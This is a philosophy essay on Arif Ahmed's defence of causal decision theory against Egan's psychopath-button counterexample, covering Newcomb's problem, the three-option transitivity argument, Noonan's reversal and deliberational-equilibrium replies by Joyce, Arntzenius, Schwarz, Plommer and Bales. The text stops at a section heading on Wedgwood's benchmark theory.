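# Arif Ahmed's "Push the Button" and causal decision theory

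## What is the psychopath button, and why was it thought to refute causal decision theory?

Arif Ahmed's *Push the Button* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2012) defends causal decision theory (CDT), the view that you should choose the act you expect to bring about the best results, holding fixed your beliefs about what the act cannot affect. The paper responds to a thought experiment about a button that kills every psychopath. Pushing the button is strong evidence that you are a psychopath yourself. CDT seems to favour pushing, but most people's intuition is firmly against it, so many philosophers concluded that CDT was false or at least needed repair.

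Ahmed thinks the intuition should be rejected. He argues that anyone who keeps it must violate transitivity in a related case with a third option, by preferring X to Y and Y to Z but not X to Z. He considers this untenable, and the abstract of *Push the Button* ends, "I conclude that CDT stands."

This may surprise readers who know Ahmed's other work, because he favours the main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. His 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* argues at length against CDT. But someone can think CDT has serious problems and still think this argument against it fails. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, had already argued that if the older and better-known problem cases don't refute CDT, the button doesn't either.

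### Newcomb's problem

The best known of those older cases is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a clear version. You face a transparent box holding £1,000 and a blue box whose contents you can't see. You may take the blue box alone, or both. Last night a demon scanned your brain and predicted your choice. She put £1,000,000 in the blue box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. Her past predictions have almost always been right.

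| | £1,000,000 in the blue box | Nothing in the blue box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the blue box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the demon has already filled the blue box or left it empty, and nothing you do now will change that. Either way, taking both pays £1,000 more. One act dominates another when it does better in every state of the world that the choice cannot affect, so taking both dominates taking one. Schwarz adds an imaginary friend who has seen inside the blue box and wants you to do well. She would advise you to take both whether the box is full or empty, so you know her advice without hearing it.

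The argument for taking only the blue box is just as short. People who do so nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both boxes nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the one-boxers got rich because the demon gave them better options. Similarly, people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but it doesn't follow that a business-class ticket would make you rich. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years without settling it.

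CDT and EDT come down on opposite sides, and the formulas show why. Both theories score an act by a weighted average. Take the ways the world might be that your act cannot affect, and call each of them a state, K. D(A and K) measures how much you would want things to go as they would if you did A in state K. Then, summing over all the states:

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) · D(A and K)

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K|A) · D(A and K)

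P(K) is your credence in K, meaning your degree of belief in it expressed as a probability. P(K|A) is your credence in K on the supposition that you do A. The formulas differ only in that EDT uses P(K|A) where CDT uses P(K). Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, shows how to get from EDT's formula to CDT's. Supposing that you do A can shift your credences by giving you information about what A would cause and about what merely goes along with A. CDT keeps the causal information, which is already included in D(A and K), and removes the non-causal information by replacing P(K|A) with P(K).

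Suppose the demon is 95% reliable and you value money in proportion to its amount. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. Under CDT, let p be your credence that the million is there. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000p, and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking both is better by 1,000 whatever p is, so a causal decision theorist can recommend it without knowing how reliable you think the demon is.

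Causalists, who hold that rational choice depends on what acts cause, complain that EDT rewards "managing the news", a charge that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, and the two are correlated only because a certain lesion tends to produce both. Mohajeri (2024), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, gives numbers for a case of this type. A long life is worth 10, a short one 0, and the pleasure of smoking adds 1 to either. Smokers have a 60% chance of cancer and non-smokers 20%. EDT then scores smoking at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 and not smoking at 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it recommends giving up a harmless pleasure because enjoying it would be a bad sign. CDT scores smoking 1 higher than not smoking. Some defenders of EDT answer that the lesion would work by giving you an urge to smoke. Once you have noticed the urge,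 they say, acting on it gives you no further evidence of the lesion, so EDT permits smoking. Gallow doubts that people can always detect their own motives in this way.

### Egan's counterexample

Andy Egan starts from this complaint in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005), which the *Philosophical Review* published in 2007. He says that examples like the smoking one converted him and other philosophers to CDT, but he argues that CDT has its own family of counterexamples. In the best known, a man named Paul must decide whether to press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks a world without psychopaths would be much better, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die. He is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button.

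Pushing doesn't turn anyone into a psychopath. As Schwarz notes in discussing the case, whether you are one is outside your present control. So "psychopath" and "not a psychopath" are states in CDT's sense, just as the full and empty boxes were. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, gives the outcomes these values:

| | You are a psychopath | You are not a psychopath |
| --- | --- | --- |
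| Push | −90 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose your credence that you are a psychopath is 0.05, but 0.95 conditional on your pushing the button. Pushing then has the following value under each theory.

U(push) = 0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 10 = −4.5 + 9.5 = 5

V(push) = 0.95 × (−90) + 0.05 × 10 = −85.5 + 0.5 = −85

Doing nothing scores 0 on both. By CDT's formula you should push, and by EDT's you should leave the button well alone.

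The two credences in this example are consistent only if you initially think you probably won't push. Your credence that you are a psychopath can't be lower than your credence that you are a psychopath who pushes, so your credence that you will push can be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%. The score of 5 therefore applies to someone who has not yet begun to lean towards pushing.

Egan thinks it is plainly irrational for Paul to press. CDT is meant to make precise the slogan that you should do what you expect will bring about the best results, but Egan argues that its formula conflicts with the slogan in this case. If Paul presses, he should expect to be causing his own death. The formula leaves this out because it uses only the credences Paul has before he supposes anything about his choice. CDT gives the right answer about smoking because it ignores what an act is a sign of, and Egan thinks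 it gives the wrong answer about the button for the same reason.

He says that, with two options, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome, unless the unlikely good outcome is good enough to justify the risk. In the example above, where there is a 95% chance that you are a psychopath if you push, a world without psychopaths would have to be worth more than 1,710 to you, instead of 10, to justify pushing.

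Egan has other cases. In one, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. She is a good shot with a reliable gun, so she thinks she would hit him if she shot. But she also knows about a brain lesion that makes people more likely to attempt murder and more likely to miss when they do, and most people who shoot have it. CDT's formula favours shooting. In another case, an infallible oracle predicts that a rabid dog will bite you. It is sensible to get vaccinated and put on thick clothes, but futile to poison the neighbours' dogs to escape the bite. Egan concedes that some people don't find it clearly irrational for Mary to shoot. But he reports that nearly everyone finds it irrational to press the button, and he needs only one successful case. His argument relies heavily on this impression of what people find obvious, so it matters a great deal whether the intuition can survive Ahmed's challenge.

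Philosophers now use the term "Egan case" for a choice in which CDT seems to favour an act that is itself strong evidence that it will cause the worst outcome. The causalist can't repeat their reply to Newcomb's problem, that the act is bad news but does no harm, because in Egan's case neither act dominates. If you are not a psychopath, pushing leaves you 10 better off, but if you are one, it leaves you 90 worse off. If p is your credence that you are a psychopath, U(push) is 10 − 100p, which is positive only when p is below 0.1. So CDT's recommendation depends on p, and pushing is strong evidence that you are a psychopath, whereas in Newcomb's problem the corresponding credence made no difference to the comparison.

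The well-informed friend doesn't help here either, because you can't work out her advice in advance. She would tell a psychopath not to push the button and anyone else to push it. Noonan makes the same point in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option* about what you yourself know beforehand. Someone about to take both boxes knows that this will get them more than taking one would, whatever the demon has done, but someone about to push the button has no such assurance about pushing.

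Egan therefore takes a position between the two theories that at least seems principled. He keeps the two-boxing verdict in Newcomb's problem and the smoking verdict in the lesion case, which rules out EDT. He also refuses to push the button, which he takes to rule out CDT. For that reason, *Egan and Agents*, a later paper that tries to rescue a revised form of EDT, presents the result as a dilemma. Egan has no replacement to propose, and writes, "I wish that I had another theory to offer in its place".

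### Changing the theory to fit the verdict

Others tried to supply one. Wedgwood's proposal scores an act only by how it compares with its alternatives within each state. Richard Jeffrey's older idea, ratificationism, is to choose an act only if you would not expect another act to do better once you had settled on it. Neither option in Egan's case passes this test. If you have settled on pushing, pushing is worth −85 and doing nothing is worth 0. If you have settled on doing nothing, your credence that you are a psychopath is no higher than 0.05, so pushing is worth at least 5. Schwarz complains that ratificationist rules often give no answer, as here, in the cases they are supposed to handle. Egan thought no version of ratificationism could work. Johan Gustafsson, in *A Note in Defence of Ratificationism* (2011), replied with a new version designed to give the intuitive answer about the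 button and Egan's other problem cases, including one with three options.

Dorothy Edgington's proposal in *Conditionals, Causation and Decision* (2011) stays closer to CDT. She keeps causation in the theory but considers how likely an act is to cause an outcome on the supposition that you perform it. Supposing you push, pushing is very likely to kill you, so you shouldn't push. In the lesion case, smoking won't shorten your life even on the supposition that you smoke, so you should smoke. These look like exactly the answers Egan wanted.

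Mohajeri argues that the second answer doesn't follow. The theory has to weigh whole outcomes, such as a short life with the pleasure of smoking. Smoking causes the pleasure, so it affects that outcome even though it doesn't affect how long you live. The weight on each outcome is then its probability given the act, which is EDT's weight, and the scores are 5 for smoking and 8 for not smoking, as before. Edgington had reached 11 and 0 by considering only whether the act affects how long you live. Mohajeri reports that Edgington agreed, in an email to him, that this was not a proper way to average the values, and that she hoped one could be found. He looks for one and finds nothing simple that works. If he is right, the conditional theory rules out Paul's pressing the button only by becoming EDT, and a causalist who adopts it must also accept that you shouldn't smoke in the lesion case.

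## How does Ahmed argue that you should push?

Wedgwood, Gustafsson and Edgington all wanted a theory that matches CDT on Newcomb's problem or the smoking case but rules out pushing Egan's button. Ahmed argues against that combination of answers. If he is right, any theory that gives both answers is wrong, however it reaches them.

Ahmed argues for pushing by adding a second button, B, to Egan's case, where the original button is A. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but it costs a small fee, and pressing it is no evidence that you are a psychopath. Weirich (2015), in a review of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the argument as three separate choices facing one person, who starts each confident that he is not a psychopath. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, a blog post on the same part of the book, sets the fee at 1 and keeps the values from Egan's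 case.

| | You are a psychopath | You are not a psychopath |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press A | −90 | 10 |
| Press B | −91 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

### The three choices

Suppose you can press B or do nothing. Your credence that you are a psychopath is 0.05, and it is still 0.05 conditional on your pressing B. So B is worth 0.05 × (−91) + 0.95 × 9 = −4.55 + 8.55 = 4, and doing nothing is worth 0. CDT and EDT both recommend pressing B, because they can disagree only when an act is evidence about the state you are in. Egan's intuition doesn't count against pressing B either, since you would expect to survive. A reader who thinks a 5% risk of death is too high for such a small gain can lower the credence without affecting the rest of the argument.

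Next, suppose you have to press one of the two buttons. The psychopaths will die whichever you choose, and if you are one of them, so will you. Your choice only affects whether you pay the fee. A is better by 1 whether or not you are a psychopath, so A dominates B. As Schwarz says, this choice has the form of a Newcomb problem. Being a psychopath corresponds to the empty box, and the fee to the £1,000. EDT tells you to pay the fee, because it scores A at −85 and B at 4. But anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has the same reason to press A.

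Egan himself takes both boxes, and his rule against choosing the act you expect to cause the worse outcome does not rule out A here. This is because if you press A, you should expect to die, but you should also think that if you had pressed B, you would have died and had to pay as well.

The remaining choice, between A and doing nothing, is the one in Egan's case. CDT's formula gives A a score of 5, but the intuitive choice is to do nothing.

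| Your options | CDT | EDT | Two-boxer who refuses to push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B or nothing | B | B | B |
| A or B | A | B | A |
| A or nothing | A | nothing | nothing |

CDT's answers fit a single ranking, with A at 5, B at 4 and doing nothing at 0. EDT's answers also fit one, with B at 4, doing nothing at 0 and A at −85. No set of scores could produce the answers in the last column, because they form a cycle in which doing nothing is better than A, A is better than B, and B is better than doing nothing.

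CDT's formula also can't rank B above nothing and nothing above A, as long as your credence that you are a psychopath stays fixed. If that credence is p, A is worth 10 − 100p and B is worth 9 − 100p. Preferring B to nothing requires p to be below 0.09, and preferring nothing to A requires it to be above 0.1. The exact fee isn't important. At a credence of 0.05, any fee below 5 leaves B better than nothing and A better than B.

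Schwarz finds the forced choice between A and B rather odd, because it is unclear why reluctance to pay a small fee would be a sign of psychopathy when the psychopaths are going to die anyway. He thinks the story makes sense only if psychopaths tend strongly to follow CDT. The probabilities are also slightly off. If A and B are your only options, and pressing A would raise your credence that you are a psychopath, then pressing B must lower it at least slightly, so B can't be perfectly neutral. But this only raises B's value according to EDT, and A is still better than B by 1 in both states, so every answer in the table stays the same.

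### What the argument assumes

You could make these three choices on three different days without contradicting yourself. To get a conflict, Ahmed has to assume that your ranking of two acts stays the same when a third act becomes available, and that your rankings are transitive.

Given both assumptions, suppose a two-boxer who refuses to push can press A, press B or do nothing. Whichever she chooses, she prefers another option. If she does nothing, she thinks B would have been better. If she presses B, she thinks she should have saved the fee by pressing A, and if she presses A, she thinks she should have done nothing. She can escape this cycle by giving up her preference for A over B, but then she loses her reason for taking both boxes. Giving up her preference for B over doing nothing would mean refusing a bet that everyone thinks is good. Ahmed wants her to give up her preference for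 doing nothing over A, which is Egan's intuition.

According to both Weirich and the abstract of *Push the Button*, CDT has to endorse A, against intuition, because otherwise the agent's preferences would not be transitive. Schwarz's summary also goes directly from "A is better than B" and "B is better than nothing" to "A is better than nothing". The argument therefore depends heavily on transitivity, which is appealing mostly because of the three-option case, where a person with circular preferences cannot defend any option against both of the others.

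Both commentators criticize the other assumption. Weirich replies that changing the options can change the grounds for preferring one act to another. Schwarz argues that your options affect what you expect yourself to do, and so how likely you should think it is that you are a psychopath.

### Why an evidentialist can defend CDT

If the assumptions hold, the argument shows that you should push Egan's button if you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It gives a one-boxer no reason to push. She presses B when the choice is between A and B, so her preferences are not circular. She prefers B to pressing nothing, and pressing nothing to A.

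Ahmed had already put the conclusion in this form in *Smokers and psychos*, two years before *Push the Button*. In one version of that preprint's abstract, he also writes that Egan's cases "add nothing new to whatever case already exists against CDT". This follows from the conditional. If CDT is wrong about the button, it is also wrong about Newcomb's problem, and anyone who knew it was wrong about Newcomb's problem already had a reason to reject it. Egan wanted a counterexample that would work on people who were happy with two-boxing, but according to Ahmed, those people can't use it.

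This is why an evidentialist can consistently defend CDT. Ahmed accepts the conditional but rejects its "if" part. "CDT stands" should therefore be read as a claim about this counterexample, because nothing in the three choices gives a one-boxer a reason to start taking both boxes.

Ahmed reuses material from "Push the Button" in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), whose preface begins, "Causality is a pointless superstition." The material appears in the chapter "Causalist objections to CDT", about people who think that causation matters to rational choice but that CDT describes its role wrongly. An opponent of CDT has a good reason to argue with them, because if their compromise fails, causalists have to defend standard CDT, which Ahmed attacks in the rest of the book.

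### Noonan runs the argument backwards

Noonan borrows the structure of his argument from Ahmed and agrees that two-boxers are committed to pushing. But he is convinced that pushing is irrational, so he concludes that two-boxing is irrational too.

Ahmed's main example uses boxes instead of buttons, with details from another of Egan's cases, Newcomb's Firebomb. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 and a firebomb. One transparent box contains $900 and another contains $1,000. You can open the opaque box alone or together with one of the transparent boxes. If the transparent box you open has a hidden trigger, the bomb goes off and burns the million. A nearly infallible predictor put triggers in both transparent boxes if he predicted that you would open the $1,000 box, and in neither otherwise. There is also a less than one in 200 million chance that a trigger is there for some unrelated reason.

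| You open | Triggers in place | No triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Opaque box and $900 box | $900 | $1,000,900 |
| Opaque box and $1,000 box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Opening the opaque box alone corresponds to doing nothing, the $900 box to Button B and the $1,000 box to Button A.

Noonan first considers a choice, with no predictor involved, between opening the opaque box alone and opening it along with the $900 box. The risk to the million costs you about half a cent on average, and you gain $900, so you should open both. He then brings in the predictor and has you choose between adding the $900 and adding the $1,000. The $1,000 box gets you $100 more whether or not the triggers are in place, so a two-boxer has to choose it.

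A referee suggested that this choice differs from Newcomb's problem because someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem leaves no money behind, whereas someone who opens the $1,000 box here leaves the $900. Noonan replies that the person in Newcomb's problem only wants to get as much money as possible, which is a different aim from leaving none behind. People who take both boxes leave nothing behind, but they usually get $1,000.

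Noonan next makes all three options available. The $900 box is inferior to the $1,000 box, and opening the opaque box alone is inferior to opening the $900 box. Noonan infers that opening the $1,000 box must be rational, unless every option is irrational. Finally, he removes the $900 box. He says that removing an inferior option can't make another option inferior if it wasn't before. So opening the $1,000 box must still be rational in Newcomb's Firebomb, where the only alternative is to open the opaque box alone, even though opening the $1,000 box will almost certainly burn a million dollars.

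Noonan's version assumes that at least one of the three options is rational. It also relies on a principle about removing options that amounts to the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which Gallow defines in *Escaping the Cycle* as the principle that adding an irrelevant option can't make an impermissible choice permissible. Noonan doesn't mention transitivity. His conclusion is also slightly weaker than Ahmed's, because he concludes only that pressing A would be a rational option, not that it is better than doing nothing. This is enough for his purposes, since he thinks pressing A is not a rational option.

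He also admits that someone already convinced she will open the $1,000 box should expect the triggers to be in place, and so think that the opaque box alone would get her more than adding the $900. But he denies that this takes away her original argument for preferring the $900 option.

He rejects pushing because it lacks the guarantee that comes with two-boxing. In the firebomb case, someone who has just decided to open the $1,000 box has to say that she would have got more by leaving it shut. Likewise, someone who has just decided to press A should now think that she would have lived if she had done nothing.

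This doesn't yet show that you should leave the $1,000 box shut, because someone who leaves it shut will also think that she would have done better by opening it. Noonan therefore adds that she can't rationally aim for the extra $1,000. She is certain to get the million if she opens only the opaque box, and virtually certain that she will never get $1,001,000. Trying for it would mean giving up something very valuable for a small chance of something only slightly better.

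A causalist shouldn't accept this. If she is confident that she will leave the $1,000 box shut, she is also confident that there are no triggers, so she thinks that opening it would very probably get her $1,001,000. She is sure she won't get that much partly because she doesn't intend to open the box, which is no reason against opening it. The chance of success becomes small if you calculate it on the supposition that she opens the box, but causalists object to weighing outcomes that way, as EDT does.

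Noonan also tentatively explains how two-boxing could be wrong even though it comes with a guarantee. The two-boxer aims to get more than she would by taking one box. Noonan thinks an aim of this kind can justify an act only if, together with your beliefs, it gives you an aim about what will actually happen. He imagines a negotiator who only wants to do better than his rival would have done in his place. The negotiator thinks his rival would have made at most $1 million, so he aims to make more than that. That aim rules out an easy deal worth $900,000, but it can't help him choose between an honest $2 million and a dishonest $3 million.

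Someone who has decided to take both boxes believes that the opaque box is empty and that one-boxing would get her nothing. She then aims to get more than nothing, and Noonan says she must still accept that she will get more than nothing if she takes one box. Here too a causalist will object that he has used the wrong conditional, because she cares about what she would get, given what is already in the box. Noonan says his main conclusion doesn't depend on the explanation.

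Noonan says that two-boxers are committed to pushing, and also that the only reason for two-boxing doesn't apply to pushing. The second premise doesn't refute the first, because the commitment doesn't come from that reason alone. You might prefer one flat to a second because it is cheaper, and the second to a third because it is quieter. You can then prefer the first flat to the third even if it isn't any cheaper. In the same way, the guarantee favours A over B, an ordinary calculation of risk favours B over nothing, and the principles about adding and removing options connect the two preferences.

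Noonan's case against pushing is weaker than it looks. If the chain of comparisons is sound, it gives two-boxers a reason to push, even without a guarantee that pushing will turn out better. So Noonan has to rely on the conviction that pushing is irrational, and that conviction has to be stronger than the case for two-boxing.

A two-boxer who shares the conviction can also reject the chain, and Noonan's own account of two-boxing helps her do so. He holds that a guaranteed advantage over the particular alternative on offer supports two-boxing. A has that advantage over B but not over doing nothing, and preferences that depend on such advantages may not fit into a single ranking.

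## Does causal decision theory really tell you to push?

Egan and Ahmed disagree about whether you should push the button, but agree that CDT tells you to. Several causalists deny this. They say the score of 5 for pushing depends on credences you can't keep while you make up your mind. Deciding to push is evidence that you are a psychopath, and you have that evidence before you move your hand. If you apply CDT's formula with the credences you have by then, it no longer favours pushing.

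Schwarz gives two reasons for doubting that CDT simply recommends pushing. First, if pushing were rational and you knew that you were rational, you would expect to push. Since you think only a psychopath would push, you then couldn't be confident that you aren't one. So Egan's description seems to fit only people who believe they are irrational, and it isn't obvious that the norms of ideal rationality apply to them in any simple way. Second, even if you started out confident that you aren't a psychopath, you would lose that confidence on deciding to push, and doing nothing would then look much better.

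If you decide to do nothing, pushing looks better again. This decision is unstable, meaning that leaning towards either act gives you reason to prefer the other. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, taking both boxes looks better to a causalist whichever way she leans.

Cantwell made a related complaint in 2010. He argued that Egan judges pushing irrational under one description of the situation, while CDT favours pushing under another description that is inconsistent with the first. He conceded that CDT can recommend an act that looks wrong once you have decided on it. His solution was to treat decision theory as a theory of rational decisions instead of rational acts.

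### Joyce's argument from free information

James Joyce's version, from his 2012 paper "Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory", is the most detailed attempt to show that CDT itself requires the updating. Plommer (2015) sets out the argument in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*. As we saw earlier, someone whose credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05 can be at most about 5% confident that he will push. But pushing has the higher expected utility by his current credences, so he must be about 95% confident that he will choose the act that is worse by his own standards. If he also believes that he maximizes expected utility, his beliefs are inconsistent.

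He can't fix this by becoming certain that he will push, because he would then think that he was a psychopath and that doing nothing was better. His beliefs are consistent only if the two acts have equal expected utility, in which case either act maximizes it.

Joyce adds that the information an agent gets from deliberating is free and relevant to the choice. By CDT's own standards, the agent does better to take it into account than to act without it, so someone who pushes because of his initial credences hasn't followed CDT properly. Once he has taken it into account, rationality requires only that he choose an act with the highest expected utility. Pushing and doing nothing are then tied, so Joyce thinks both are permissible.

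### Where deliberation stops

Schwarz works out where the updating leads. He keeps the values from Egan's case but treats pushing as conclusive evidence that you are a psychopath, and doing nothing as conclusive evidence that you aren't. Your credence that you are a psychopath then equals your credence q that you will push, so pushing is worth −90q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 100q.

| Credence that you will push | Value of pushing | Value of doing nothing |
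| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 5% | 5 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | −90 | 0 |

When you are less than 10% inclined to push, pushing looks better and you lean further towards it, but above 10% doing nothing looks better and you lean back. The only stable state is to be exactly 10% inclined to push. Schwarz thinks CDT recommends this state of indecision rather than either act. In almost every ordinary choice, the recommended state is one in which you have settled on an act, so it does no harm to say that CDT recommends the act.

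Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, had already defended a similar view, based on the philosopher Brian Skyrms's work on deliberation. Arntzenius has no strong intuition that pushing is wrong. He objects to standard CDT because someone facing the button can foresee regretting whichever decision they make, which he thinks a rational person should never be able to do. In his example, Johnny begins with a credence of 0.01 that he is a psychopath. Pushing is worth −100 to him if he is one and 10 if he isn't, so its expected utility is 8.9. But his credence conditional on pushing is 0.9, so the expected utility falls to −89 once he has decided to push.

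Arntzenius suggests that Johnny should change his mind gradually. When pushing looks better, he slightly raises his credence that he will push, adjusts his credence that he is a psychopath to match, and recalculates. He repeats this until he has no reason to change again. By then his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, and his credence that he will push is 10/99, or about 10%. Arntzenius prints slightly different figures, but these follow from his assumptions. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one such stopping point if there are finitely many acts and states, and small changes in your credences make only small differences to how you update them. If there are several, Arntzenius thinks you should be at one with the highest utility.

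### What happens to Ahmed's inference

On this view, your credence that you are a psychopath depends on which of Ahmed's three choices you face. When you have to press A or B, A dominates, so you become confident that you will press A and therefore that you are a psychopath. You expect −90 from A and think B would have given you −91. But when you choose between A and doing nothing, A is worth 0. The table below gives the values at the end of deliberation, using the original credence of 0.05 for the choice between B and nothing.

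| Your options | Credence that you are a psychopath | A | B | Nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B or nothing | 0.05 | | 4 | 0 |
| A or B | about 1 | −90 | −91 | |
| A or nothing | 0.1 | 0 | | 0 |
| A, B or nothing | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Schwarz concludes that Ahmed's inference fails. You can prefer A to B in one choice and B to nothing in another without having to prefer A to nothing, because you have different beliefs about yourself each time.

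Ahmed asks what you should do when all three options are available. Schwarz answers that you should be 90% inclined to do nothing, 10% inclined to press A, and not at all inclined to press B. In that state, A and doing nothing are tied, and B is worse than both because it is worth 0.1 × (−91) + 0.9 × 9 = −1, so there is no cycle.

This reply works only if you can tell which way you are leaning. Someone who finds out what she has decided only by watching herself do it would keep her credence at 0.05 in all three choices. In her case CDT's formula does favour pushing, and Ahmed's inference is correct. Schwarz admits that we can perhaps imagine such a person, but says that real people aren't like this and that ideally rational people plausibly aren't either.

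Ahmed discusses this kind of reply in his 2014 book but presents it as an alternative to CDT. The disagreement is partly about what to call "CDT". Joyce's point about free information is a good reason to side with the causalists, because it relies only on expected utility and doesn't add a new rule about regret.

### Can you be confident without preferring either act?

Schwarz reports that Ahmed also objects to Arntzenius's version. You are supposed to be 90% confident that you will refrain, even though you are indifferent between refraining and pushing. Ahmed asks how this could be so, and whether it would mean that you had given up your agency. If you have no more reason to refrain than to push, you seem to be predicting your own choice as you would predict someone else's.

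Schwarz replies with the example of Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally good stacks of hay. You could pick one stack and then be confident that you would go to it, while still thinking the other was just as good, and nobody would say that you had lost your agency.

I don't think the hay example is close enough to this case, because picking one stack doesn't make the other look better. If you resolve not to push, your credence that you are a psychopath drops below 0.1, and you are no longer indifferent. So, unlike your confidence in the hay example, your 90% confidence here can't come from a resolution.

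Schwarz's other reply is more relevant, but it concedes part of the objection. He suggests that you may have "reduced agency" when a decision is unstable. You can't rationally decide in favour of either act, so some process in your mind that doesn't respond to reasons has to determine which one you do. You have full control over how undecided you are, but only probabilistic control over what your body does.

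### Plommer's objection to mixed decisions

Plommer accepts Joyce's account of what your credences should be, but he thinks Joyce and Arntzenius both miscalculate the value of a mixed decision. A mixed decision is usually understood as a decision to do each act with a certain probability. If its value were the probability-weighted average of the two acts' values, it would be worth 0 whenever both acts were worth 0. You could then decide to push with a probability of 10% and have nothing to regret.

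Plommer explains the mistake with a bet about pets. An animal shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, and has tossed a coin to decide whether to send cats or dogs. An even $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is one that he is a dog. But a friend proposes that you bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. If you agree, you are certain to lose, because the same coin toss determines both which bet you make and which bet wins.

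The button case has the same problem. If a mixed decision leads you to push, pushing will probably kill you. In Schwarz's example, you have a 10% chance of pushing and are certainly a psychopath if you do, so the mixed decision is worth 0.1 × (−90) = −9. In Plommer's own example, pushing is weaker evidence and the right probability of pushing is 1/22, so the mixed decision is worth about −4.3. Either act alone would be worth 0, so you would regret the mixed decision too. Plommer proves that this holds for every mixed decision in a two-option Egan case, as long as your credence in each state given each act doesn't depend on how you choose.

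You might object that a random process in your head can't reveal anything about whether you are a psychopath, in which case the average is correct. Plommer replies that pushing would then not be evidence that you are a psychopath, and Egan's case requires that it is.

Arntzenius can avoid the objection because he takes a mixed decision to be the credences you have about your own acts at the end of deliberation, not something you do. On his view, which he admits is odd, decision theory evaluates only those credences. Schwarz seems more exposed, because he says you have full control over your state of indecision. If staying undecided is worth −9, it is hard to see why CDT would recommend it to someone who could settle on doing nothing instead.

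Plommer concludes that every decision in such a case is open to regret, so rationality can't require you to avoid regret. But Plommer doesn't explain how anyone manages to push. If Paul sees his hand moving towards the button, he becomes more confident that he will push, and then he wants to stop. To carry on, he would have to stick to a decision he now considers a mistake.

### The price of having no definite answer

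The main drawback of the causalist reply is that CDT no longer recommends a definite act in Egan's case. Joyce permits both acts, Arntzenius evaluates only your credences, and Schwarz tells you to be undecided. None of them says that pushing is irrational, though most people find it obvious that it is. The danger still affects how inclined you should be to push. If pushing were worth −990 to a psychopath instead of −90, you should be only 1% inclined to push, but pushing still wouldn't be a mistake by CDT's standards. Ahmed's defence of CDT is also counterintuitive, but it at least recommends a definite act.

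Some causalists have looked for a way for CDT to rule out pushing. Weirich suggests that CDT could have separate principles for evaluating acts and for choosing them. Pushing might have the higher expected utility but be the worse choice once you consider how much it is worth given that you do it. In the original example, pushing has an expected utility of 5, but its value given that you push is −85. But the principle of choice can't simply be to pick the act with the highest value given that you do it, because that is EDT.

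Risk aversion might also explain why you should refrain. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated*, argues that causalists can either adopt a risk-averse form of CDT or hold that risk aversion is irrational and reject the intuition to play it safe. He applies this to several unstable decisions, though he doesn't think it solves all of CDT's problems. Appealing to risk aversion wouldn't help in Schwarz's example, because once you had settled on refraining, you would be certain that you weren't a psychopath, and pushing would look like a sure gain of 10.

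Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, is less worried about instability. He considers a two-stage betting problem from Ahmed's book in which a predictor simulates people's thoughts. CDT can become unstable there, but Neal argues that reasonable ways of resolving this lead to a sensible decision. This is some encouragement for causalists, though they would still have to say which decision about the button is sensible.

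Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, gives a definite answer by applying CDT to intentions instead of acts. In his version, the button deactivates androids, and Lil is 99% confident that she is human. Pressing is worth −95 to her if she is an android and 5 if she isn't, so intending to press initially has an expected value of 4. Once she intends to press, she becomes 99% confident that she is an android, and the expected value falls to −94.

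Bales thinks rational people reconsider an intention when much more seems to be at stake than when they formed it, and stick to it when much less does. Someone who resolves while sober not to drive home drunk shouldn't reopen the question after a few beers just to avoid a minor inconvenience. On this view, Lil should give up her intention to press when her life seems to be at stake, but once she has decided to refrain, she shouldn't reconsider for a smaller benefit. If she foresees all this, intending to press would only waste effort, so CDT favours intending to refrain from the start.

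Bales's defence depends on the rule about reconsidering, because if Lil applied CDT again after deciding to refrain, she would find that pressing was better. The defence also doesn't answer Ahmed's challenge. Someone who follows it would still give the same three answers as the two-boxer who refuses to push, and Bales would have to explain how that can be rational.

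## Can the ranking of two acts depend on what else is on offer?

A two-boxer who refuses to push prefers A to B, B to doing nothing, and doing nothing to A. She could accept this cycle and deny that it is irrational. On this view, her preference for A over B applies only when A and B are the only options. Wedgwood's theory of choice works this way.

### Wedgwood's benchmark theory

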